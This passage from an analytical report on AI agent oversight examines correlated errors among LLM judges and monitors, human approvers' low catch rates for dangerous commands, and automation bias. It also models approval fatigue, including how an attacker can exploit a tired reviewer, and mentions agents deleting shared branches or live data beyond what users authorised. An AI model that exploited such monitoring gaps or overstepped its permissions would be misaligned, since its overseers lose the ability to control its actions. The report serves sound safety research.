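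For monitors, however, this measure leaves out the most important information, which is how often two monitors are wrong about the same action. A monitor that can only allow or block has one way to be wrong about a given action, so two monitors that are both wrong always agree.

### Nine judges, two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how independent the mistakes of language models are when they act as *judges*, grading or classifying text. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which newer models have since overtaken. In the main test, a *natural language inference* task, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. Kohli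 repeated the test on 1,000 items from each of two other datasets, one of which asks which of two hypotheses is the better explanation.

In the main test the judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the items, and the average correlation between two judges' errors (φ) was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into *effective votes*, the number of independent judges that would carry as much information. Averaging k independent errors divides their variance by k, but correlation multiplies the result by 1 + (k−1)φ, so k judges are equivalent to k/(1 + (k−1)φ) independent ones. Nine judges therefore give 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding judges soon adds little, since five already give just under 2 effective votes and no number of judges could give more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, at this correlation.

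To measure how this affects accuracy, Kohli simulated judges who had the same individual error patterns but voted independently, after allowing for some items being harder than others. Their majority vote was right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, 22 percentage points less, and the best single judge scored 71.8%. On the other two datasets, the real panel fell short of the simulated one by 14.0 and 7.6 points, and the best single judge was clearly more accurate than the real panel. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 main items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

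More sophisticated ways of combining the judges' votes barely helped. Weighting each judge by its accuracy raised the main result only to 72.2%, even though the weights were based on the correct answers. Dawid–Skene, a standard method that infers each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, lowered it to 70.7%. Neither method closed more than 11% of the shortfall on any dataset. A third method, which gives less weight to correlated judges, closed 21% on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority vote on another. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456.

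Mixing model families did not make the judges' mistakes independent either. Judges from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, only a little above the 0.39 for judges from different families. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from different families.

Results for other panels are similar. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on the same three tasks and again found about two effective votes (1.97 to 2.23). In *RoPoLL* (2026), 13 judges rated answers to users' requests, with average correlations between 0.49 and 0.71. At those correlations, even an unlimited panel would be worth only 1.4 to 2.0 effective votes. Asking one model several times is usually worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 within single-model juries.

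### From sentence pairs to commands

Deciding whether one sentence implies another seems very different from deciding whether a command will destroy a colleague's work, and Kohli concedes that correlations may differ in tasks such as code review. The answer key is also disputable. At least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 main items, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be defensible readings that a minority of people also had. That cannot explain all the shared errors, though, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on those 179 clearer items. It was worth 1.99 in a separate test, in which the judges chose the better of two answers and the correct choice was fixed.

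The tasks are also more alike than they look, because most of the misses that Anthropic examined concerned what the user had consented to. Judging whether "clean up old branches" permits deleting branches on a shared server is much like judging whether one sentence implies another when the answer is ambiguous. The mistakes of Kohli's judges overlapped less on the clearer items than on the full set, so a second model may well be least useful on the commands that the first one finds hard.

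One of Kohli's results does not carry over directly to a gate that blocks an action as soon as any monitor flags it. Kohli's panel decided by majority, so several weak judges could outvote a strong one. With the gate, a second monitor cannot overturn a correct block by the first, so there is no reason to expect the best monitor to catch more dangerous actions alone. The second monitor will still add fewer catches than its own catch rate suggests, and it adds its own false alarms.

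The correlation of 0.39 also combines errors of every kind, although a monitor's misses and false alarms have very different consequences. The figure gives good reason to doubt that two monitors are independent, but it is a poor estimate of how much the errors of any particular pair overlap. To measure that overlap, a developer has to run both monitors on the same dangerous actions and count how many both miss.

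### Shared errors that look like agreement

Gorbett and colleagues measured *false agreement*, in which two models both accept the same false claim, much as two monitors might both miss the same dangerous action. They tested 15 openly available models on five datasets, both by asking the models directly and by training probes to read a verdict from each model's internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type of probe, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

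The formula at the start of this section explains why. Part of the joint miss rate comes from correlation, and the rest comes from p₁p₂, which depends only on how often each model errs. In the invented example with two 10% miss rates, halving the correlation would cut the joint misses from 4.5% to 2.8%. Halving both miss rates at the same correlation would cut them to 2.1%. A more diverse monitor is a poor choice if it is also much less accurate. False agreement also ranged from 0.5% to 29% between individual pairs of models, so measuring it for a given pair is far more useful than checking which companies made the models.

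Shared errors are hard to measure once a system is in use, because nobody knows which of the approved actions were dangerous. Gorbett and colleagues partly solve this by asking two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. The number of such cases is a minimum for how often the models agree on a wrong answer, and counting them doesn't require knowing the right answers. Monitors could similarly be asked whether the user authorised a deletion and, separately, whether the user did not authorise it.

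On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. Without labels, the check could prove that at least 2% to 11% of these jointly accepted claims were false. It cannot detect the mistake when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers look the same as correct ones. A monitor trained to be consistent will make mostly this kind of mistake, so a low count of proven errors is weak reassurance.

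Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to rank the jointly accepted claims by how likely they were to be false. Within a dataset, 31% to 48% of the claims in its top tenth were false, compared with 5% to 18% of claims chosen at random. A person with time to review a tenth of the approvals would find many more false claims with such a ranking. But on an unfamiliar dataset, the detector lost about half of its advantage over guessing.

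Perhaps a different type of model would make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* with *decision models*, which return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. They compared two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 judgements that people had also made. The language models cost at least 16 times as much to run and were often no more accurate.

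But Jev and the language models often made the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the three language models' verdicts with Jev's 84 most confident errors on graded scales. The models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of these verdicts, whereas independent errors would have given about 50%. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Larger models from the same three companies repeated Jev's confident errors almost as often, at 95%. Human raters had disagreed on most of the Jev errors that more than one person had rated, so some of these cases were matters of opinion.

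This limits a common way to save money, in which a cheap model decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a better one. The cheap model's confident errors never reach the second model, which would usually have repeated them anyway. In simulations with Jev first and inexpensive language models second, the pair beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when Rao and Callison-Burch used the correct answers to set the confidence threshold. On most test sets, the pair matched the best language model at less than half the cost.

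### What a panel still adds

A second checker can still be worth having even if its errors overlap with the first's. Kohli points out that Verga and colleagues, who argued for panels in a 2024 paper, compared them with the average judge, not the best one. Kohli's own panel also beat its average member in the main test, where it was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 67.5%. A developer without labelled examples can't identify the best judge, so the average is the fairer comparison in that case.

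In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, a panel of 21 judge configurations outperformed its best member, even though the panel was worth only 2.6 independent votes. Model family mattered more in this study, with correlations of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

The coding-agent experiment shows most clearly that majority voting reduces failures, but by much less than it would if the programs failed independently. When Ron and colleagues combined the 48 programs in every possible group of three, voting cut the average number of failures by two thirds, from 387 per million inputs to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the average group would have had less than one failure per million inputs, so a calculation that assumed independence would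 have underestimated the remaining failures several hundredfold.

### Making checkers differ

Li and colleagues examined every possible panel of five and of seven judges on four datasets. In all eight cases, they found panels that were both more accurate and more diverse than a panel of the most accurate models. Swapping at most two members of that panel was enough to raise their measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The swaps replaced some of the six most accurate models, which had largely duplicated one another, with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. The gain in accuracy is modest, and finding the right swaps requires labelled examples, but the result is a good argument against choosing monitors one at a time from a leaderboard.

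Kohli calculates that halving the average correlation to 0.20 would give nine judges 3.5 effective votes instead of 2.2 and close about half of the accuracy shortfall, but leaves open whether any mix of models can achieve that reduction.

Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends varying the method of checking as well, by using human review, rule-based checks and models with different training histories. It also advises treating unanimous agreement among AI agents as a possible warning sign, especially in ambiguous or novel situations. Unanimity is still evidence of a correct answer, however, since Kohli's judges were right 91% of the time when they were unanimous and 63% of the time when they disagreed. It is much weaker evidence than nine independent votes would be.

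Work by He and Yu on shared sources suggests that better evidence can help when another opinion would not. *JuryProbe* (2026) studies panels that judge factual claims without looking anything up, and whose members may all accept the same corrupted fact. It measures how prone a panel is to this error and checks the riskier approvals against outside evidence.

For the branch deletion, a few lines of ordinary code could prevent the deletion of any branch that someone else changed last. The rule would also block some deletions that the whole team wanted, and it would miss other kinds of dangerous commands. But it doesn't depend on interpreting "clean up old branches", so a misreading shared by several language models would not affect it. A human approver differs from a language model in more ways than any rule does, although people and classifiers can also miss the same actions.

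## How often does a human approver catch a dangerous action?

A human approver should catch some of the commands that an AI monitor misses. The approver may know that a colleague still needs a branch, or may notice that a command has nothing to do with the task. But dangerous requests are rare among many harmless ones, and the available measurements suggest that people are bad at spotting them.

### One dangerous command per session

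The most direct measurement comes from a coding study by Anthropic, which makes Claude Code. Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

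The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Based on sampling variation alone, the true human refusal rate for such testers and commands is probably between 12% and 16%.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but if the testers who clicked fastest also got through the most prompts, the late commands may have gone mainly to people who were careless from the start. Shorter sessions would help only to the extent that fatigue caused the drop.

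### What the person adds to the classifier

Anthropic also counted 800 commands that the classifier blocked but the tester approved, and 6 that the tester refused but the classifier allowed. The other entries in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

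If a command ran only when both the classifier and the person allowed it, they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, raising the catch rate from the classifier's 89.0% to 89.6%. The combined figure is calculated from the published counts, because Anthropic tested the two separately. To stop the six additional commands, someone would have had to read every prompt in all 1,053 sessions.

If the testers and the classifier had missed commands independently, the testers would have refused about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They refused 6 (5%). If every session were an independent trial, a shortfall this large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred, but the evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same few commands. The commands that got past the classifier therefore seem to have been harder than average for people to catch too.

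The correlation (φ) between the person's misses and the classifier's is 0.09, which is not comparable with the 0.39 that Kohli found for AI judges. Because the person misses 86% of commands and the classifier 11%, φ could not exceed 0.14 even if the person missed everything that the classifier missed. The person's low catch rate matters more here than the overlap. If their misses had been completely independent, the joint catch rate would have risen only to 90.5%, whereas a person who caught half of the classifier's misses would have raised it to 94.5%.

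All of this assumes that the classifier and the person can each stop a command. In auto mode, the agent can respond to a block by asking the user for approval, so the user may be able to overrule the classifier. If the testers had been asked about all 937 blocked commands and had answered as they did in the experiment, they would have approved 800, and the catch rate would have fallen from 89% to 13%. The real drop would probably be smaller, because a request that follows a block is itself a warning. Anthropic also designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

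### How far the result carries over

Anthropic was testing its own product and had commercial reasons to want a good result. It reports that users of auto mode on its business plans produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes) than others. It also chose to compare the classifier with an average user clicking through prompts, which is a less demanding comparison than a careful reviewer. In its earlier account of auto mode, Anthropic called the classifier "arguably a regression" for people who examine every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

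The artificial setting could have made testers either more or less likely to catch dangerous commands. They had no code of their own to lose, and a developer with a real database at risk might check more carefully. On the other hand, people who know someone is evaluating them usually try to do well. The dangerous commands were also meant to be obvious, and testers still approved 86% of them.

Real dangerous commands tend to be less obvious, because they often resemble what the user asked for, as the branch deletion did. On Anthropic's 52 real cases of this kind, an earlier version of the classifier missed 17%, compared with 11% in the experiment. Nobody has published a comparable figure for people. Employees had refused some of those 52 actions, so people do catch such commands, but because the set was built partly from those refusals, it doesn't measure how many they let through.

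These doubts don't make it likely that the testers were better than the classifier. To match it, they would have had to refuse more than six times as many commands as they did. The exact figure of 13.6% and the six-command gain from adding a person are much less certain, since both depend on how attentive these particular testers were.

### Approvals in everyday use

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though an earlier post put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex. But the approval rate is poor evidence on its own, because most requests are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The AI reviewer in OpenAI's snapshot of Codex approves 99% of requests, and that rate doesn't show that it fails to check them.

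Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently do read some of what the software asks them to approve. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent will do, and it comes up less often than a command. Many of the rejections probably concern the plan's quality rather than its safety, because rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes. Still, people seem to use their judgement more on plans than on commands, which supports Drexler's idea of having them choose among plans.

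Many users have also turned off some or all approval requests. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks, so the human approver's catch rate in those sessions is zero.

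*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents harming people's files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. Some reports had both problems. A prompt may show only that the agent is about to run a script called setup.py, for example, when the dangerous part is inside the script. Reading the prompt more carefully would not help the approver much in such a case. Because the study covers only reports of harm, it cannot show how often approval works.

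*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt it when necessary review its approval requests less closely. Some may be relying on interruption instead, which could be reasonable if they act in time, but a deletion takes effect at once. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents had done, so most had no systematic way to discover a bad approval later.

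Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions had been flagged for review by its safety systems and came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and again for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harmful actions of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

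This comparison involves real work, but it is weaker evidence about the approver than the experiment is. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they worked on live systems, where mistakes are more serious. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they would change if the safety systems flagged harmless auto-mode sessions more readily. Finally, in manual mode a broad rule may have approved some harmful commands before anyone saw them, whereas auto mode ignores such rules. The difference between 6.3% and 2.4% may therefore partly reflect commands that nobody reviewed, rather than mistakes by approvers.

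### Why other studies find higher catch rates

People did much better in an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which had no connection with an AI company. Participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and took about eight seconds per decision.

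This task was easier than Anthropic's in several ways. The session had only 18 prompts, each described the action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal, compared with one per session in Anthropic's study. Research on visual inspection has found that people overlook targets more often when targets are rare (the *low-prevalence effect*). Dangerous commands are rare in ordinary coding, so Anthropic's figure may be closer to what happens there, even though the testers' work was artificial.

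Yan's experiment also tested letting a person overrule a monitor. For another 44 participants, an AI model decided which actions needed a person's approval. It referred ten actions to them, including all seven that went too far. The participants approved those seven 46% of the time, which left a catch rate of 53.9%, no better than when people had decided everything. The calculation above has the same weakness, because testers could lift the classifier's blocks.

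Some approvals in this study were not mistakes. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most participants allowed. Excluding that call, the catch rates were about 68% for people who decided on every action and 60% for those who saw only the actions the model passed to them. Yan counts approving any of the other actions as a failure because the task did not require them, but a participant may have wanted travel insurance, for example.

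A person who reviews finished work has more time than one who answers a prompt. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed small tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. The programmers found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

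A programmer's confidence was therefore almost useless for judging whether the review had worked. Time spent was a better sign. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. More skilled Python programmers resolved more defects, but people with more experience of AI agents did not. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, their success rate rose from 28% to 51% in the next three. This suggests feedback about missed defects can help, although participants may also have learned what the experiment was about.

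Supervision can also work well when the person knows what to look for. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied websites with *dark patterns*, designs that trick people into choices they would not otherwise make. Supervising an agent made participants less likely to fall for them in 14 of 16 tasks. But participants concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and paid less attention to the rest of the page. An approver who sees only the next command has an even narrower view.

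### Automation bias

Psychologists who study aviation have long known that a reliable machine can make the person supervising it less watchful. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for other information. It leads to *omission errors*, in which the person overlooks a problem because the aid didn't report it, and *commission errors*, in which the person follows the aid's advice even though other information contradicts it.

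In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both errors with a simplified flight simulator. Eighty students had to keep a symbol on a moving target, watch several gauges and respond when their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Only half had an aid that announced these events. The researchers told that group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

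The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students who had never had one. The aid also gave wrong instructions six times, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although a glance at the gauges or map would have shown the mistake. They did so even though they thought the aid was less reliable than it was. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

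Students with the aid still gave more correct responses overall, about 89 out of 100 compared with 84 without it. An aid can therefore improve the total result while making the person much worse at catching its failures. If this carries over to coding agents, a developer who knows that a classifier checks every command may stop looking for the ones it misses. Anthropic's experiment didn't measure this effect, because the testers answered ordinary permission prompts without seeing a classifier's verdict. A person who saw "checked: safe" beside each command might add fewer than six catches.

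Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The system was simulated and was wrong on 12 of the last 40 images, so the experiment measured people's response to advice rather than a real product's performance.

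People can catch some of an automated adviser's errors and still follow more than half of its bad advice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants chose a manoeuvre with the help of an automated adviser. They accepted its recommendation 75.3% of the time when it was right and 56.6% of the time when it was wrong.

### Adding a second person

An organisation that doubts a single approver may want two. Skitka's second experiment tested whether pairs do better by comparing 48 students working alone with 96 working in pairs. In each pair, one student acted as pilot and made all the responses. The other helped watch for events while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

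The pairs did not do significantly better than the individuals. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. If two students each missed 31% of the unannounced events (1.85 of six) independently, both would miss the same event only about 0.6 times in six. This estimate is rough because some events may have been harder than others, but a benefit of that size should have been easy to see. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000), the published version of the study, reports that pairs and individuals were equally likely to make both kinds of error.

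Reminders didn't significantly reduce errors either, whether participants were told they must verify everything the aid told them or saw the word "Verify" with each of its messages. Explaining automation bias to participants did reduce the number of wrong instructions they followed, to 2.59 of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but it had no effect on how many unannounced events they missed. This makes some sense, because people can check an instruction when it arrives, but nothing prompts them to look for an event the aid hasn't reported.

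One possible reason pairs do worse than expected is *social loafing*, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews earlier work on a simulated chemical plant, where people checked an automated system less when they had a partner. In one study, the two partners together did not check significantly more than one person working alone.

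In Cymek's own experiments, people searched images for rare targets, much as radiologists search mammograms. Two people inspected each image, one after the other. The second inspector spent significantly less time searching when the first one's marks were visible, but when the marks were hidden, neither inspector made less effort than people working alone. In both conditions, pairs still found more targets than one person did.

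A second approver can therefore help, depending on how the two people work together. Skitka's pairs shared one screen and one set of responses, which made it easy to leave the watching to the other person, whereas Cymek's inspectors each had to complete a search. For a dangerous command, it is probably better to ask two people separately and show neither the other's answer until both have decided. Cymek's result suggests this could also increase false alarms, since paired inspectors who couldn't see earlier marks together raised more of them than people working alone.

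### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring or law enforcement, and recognises that overseers may trust a machine too much. It usually won't apply to an ordinary coding agent. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider must supply the system in a way that lets overseers understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely.

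The provider must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Skitka's results partly support this approach, because explaining the bias helped people reject wrong instructions. They also suggest that awareness will do little about problems the system never reports. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, and an approver with the authority, training and stop button it requires could still approve most dangerous actions. Regulators have a reason to ask for measurements because oversight must be effective, but the article does not prescribe any.

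The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces. An organisation may act on a match only after at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply if EU or national law considers the second check disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, which are among the settings where a false match can do the most harm.

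The word "separately" rules out a crew like Skitka's, in which two people share one decision. The article doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first one's conclusion, and Cymek's experiments suggest that withholding it would be better. Even then, both people start from the match the system proposed, so automation bias could lead them to the same mistake.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The rules apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't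 change.

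## Can asking for more approvals make a system less safe?

When a monitor is unsure about a command, it can ask the developer to approve it. Each prompt adds a check but also uses up some of the developer's attention. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands the longer a session had lasted, an effect Anthropic calls *approval fatigue*. If the effect is strong enough, prompts about harmless commands may remove more protection than they add.

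### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turned this worry into a simple model. A monitor gives each proposed action a risk score. Actions that score below a threshold run at once, and the rest go to a person. The person's reliability r, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends on ℓ, the number of reviews so far:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

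Up to the capacity C, the reviewer catches every dangerous action (reliability 1.0). After that, reliability falls by a fixed amount (the slope) with each review until it reaches a minimum, r_min. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and the minimum at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the 45th review is 20 past capacity, so reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6. From the 65th review on, reliability is 0.2, so the reviewer approves four out of five dangerous actions.

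The monitor can therefore err by escalating too little, so that dangerous actions run without anyone seeing them, or too much, so that the reviewer is worn out by the time a dangerous action arrives. Turan added up both kinds of miss at different escalation thresholds, using 125 actions that a coding agent might propose.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at best rate | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
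|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking for approval of every action lets through 13 to 17 percentage points more of the dangerous actions than asking at the best rate. If the reviewer never tired, Turan's costs would favour escalating almost everything, because the monitor could catch every dangerous action only by flagging nearly every safe one too.

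An attacker can also exploit the reviewer's fatigue. In another simulation, Turan compared a monitor that escalated 88% of routine actions with one that escalated 26%. With the first, the reviewer ended up approving a malicious action about 80% of the time. With the second, the reviewer stayed reliable for longer, but a persistent attacker eventually succeeded just as often.

### What counts as danger

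The shares of dangerous actions let through are high partly because Turan chose hard cases, including 54 ambiguous actions, 23 disguised or hostile ones and 12 that look alarming but are harmless. Turan labelled 42 of the 125 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. That makes these shares a rough measure, since a careful person might rightly approve many of the 52.

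Other reviewers might also have labelled the actions differently. Turan had three language-model reviewers, each playing a persona with a different attitude to risk, label the same set. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, which is usually described as moderate (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Giving the reviewers different personas built in some of this disagreement, so real developers might agree more or less.

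### Does the result depend on the assumed fatigue?

Turan acknowledges that the curve follows from the fatigue assumed in the model and is not a finding about real people. Reviewers in the model also start out perfectly reliable, whereas Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. Turan argues that lower initial reliability would worsen the totals but not change the curve's shape.

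Suppose, as an invented test case, that an agent proposes 100 actions, 20 of them dangerous, and the monitor puts 18 of those 20 among the 40 it rates riskiest. The dangerous actions are spread evenly through whatever the reviewer sees. The table shows how many dangerous actions the reviewer would stop on average. The first two rows use Turan's capacity of 25. The last row uses a real decline that *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) takes from an older study of mammogram reading. Radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and the calculation assumes that it fell steadily.

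| Reviewer's reliability | Stopped if asked about the riskiest 40 | Stopped if asked about all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Turan's model: from 100% to 20% | 16.9 | 11.1 |
| Same decline, but starting at 17% | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Steady 17% | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Mammogram readers: from 78% to 66% | 13.6 | 14.4 |

If the reviewer's reliability starts lower but falls in the same proportion, Turan is right about the shape of the curve. Multiplying the whole curve by 0.17 doesn't change which escalation rate is best. But choosing that rate then stops only about one more dangerous action, instead of about six, and at least 17 of the 20 get through either way. For a reviewer this weak, a better monitor or clearer prompts would help far more than choosing the right number of prompts.

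The shape disappears if the reviewer doesn't tire, or tires as slowly as the radiologists did. In those rows, asking about everything is slightly better, at least if the reviewer's time isn't counted. The decline among Anthropic's testers was nearly as steep as Turan assumes, though fatigue may explain only part of it.

The result also depends on the monitor distinguishing dangerous actions from safe ones. If it picked its 40 actions at random, only eight would be dangerous on average. Turan's reviewer would stop 7.5 of those, fewer than the 11.1 the reviewer would stop if asked about every action. Asking for fewer approvals therefore helps when the prompts a developer removes are mostly about safe actions, and fatigue alone is not a reason to do it.

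In ordinary coding, most approval requests would probably be for harmless actions, because dangerous actions are much rarer than in Turan's set. A reviewer asked to approve every action would therefore be far over capacity for most of the day.

But tired people do not always err towards approval. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning, which means they raised more false alarms. Someone reviewing permission prompts can get through them quickly by approving each one, and a radiologist has no equivalent shortcut. Turan's assumption is therefore plausible for coding, but nobody has fitted the curve to real reviewers of agent actions.

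### Learning when to defer to a person

Turan does not claim that these ideas are new. Since the 1950s, computer scientists have studied when a machine should pass a decision to a person. In the oldest approach, *rejection learning*, a classifier hands a person any case where its confidence is too low. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel's *Predict Responsibly* (2017) introduced *learning to defer*, which also takes the person's mistakes into account. The ideal rule is to defer only if the person is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. A classifier with a 70% chance of being right should defer to a doctor who gets such cases right 80% of the time, but not to one who gets them right 60% of the time.

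*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) points out that this rule ignores workload, so if one expert is better than everyone else, that expert gets every case. The paper's system estimates how likely each person is to err on each case, then assigns cases to minimise the total cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload limit. In tests with nine simulated fraud analysts, it reduced that cost by 8.4% on average.

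Alves and colleagues also warn against training the classifier to specialise in the cases it will keep. Such a classifier is weakest on the cases it normally passes to people, so it will do badly if they are away and it has to decide those cases too.

The limits in that system are fixed, and the analysts don't get worse as they work. Zhang and colleagues included fatigue in their simulation, where reviewers start at 65% to 90% accuracy, improve briefly as they warm up, and then decline with each case. Dividing the cases between person and machine was more accurate than giving them all to either one when reviewers tired, but not when they stayed highly accurate. This fits the example above, where asking for fewer approvals helped only if reliability fell steeply.

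Mou and colleagues' system learns how a person's accuracy usually changes over a session instead of assuming that fatigue follows a set curve. It also adjusts when recent answers turn out right or wrong. They tested it on recorded answers from three image labellers whose accuracy had drifted. Overall accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher than with a system that ignored time, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. They also point out that a system that rarely defers to a person cannot detect when that person has recovered, and suggest deferring occasionally to check.

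This is harder to apply to approvals for two reasons. First, the feedback requires someone to establish whether the person's decision was right, and a wrongly approved command may go unnoticed for weeks. Second, when the person tires, learning to defer gives the decision back to the machine. That makes sense for labelling images, where only accuracy counts. But an approver is there partly because the monitor may make errors it can't detect, and giving the monitor more authority whenever the approver tires weakens that protection. Mou and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that experts should remain able to override the system.

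Neither Turan's model nor learning to defer includes a third option, which is to wait. A developer who has answered 60 prompts could leave the branch deletion until the next morning. The work would take longer, but most clean-up isn't urgent.

### Four ways to spend a reviewer's attention

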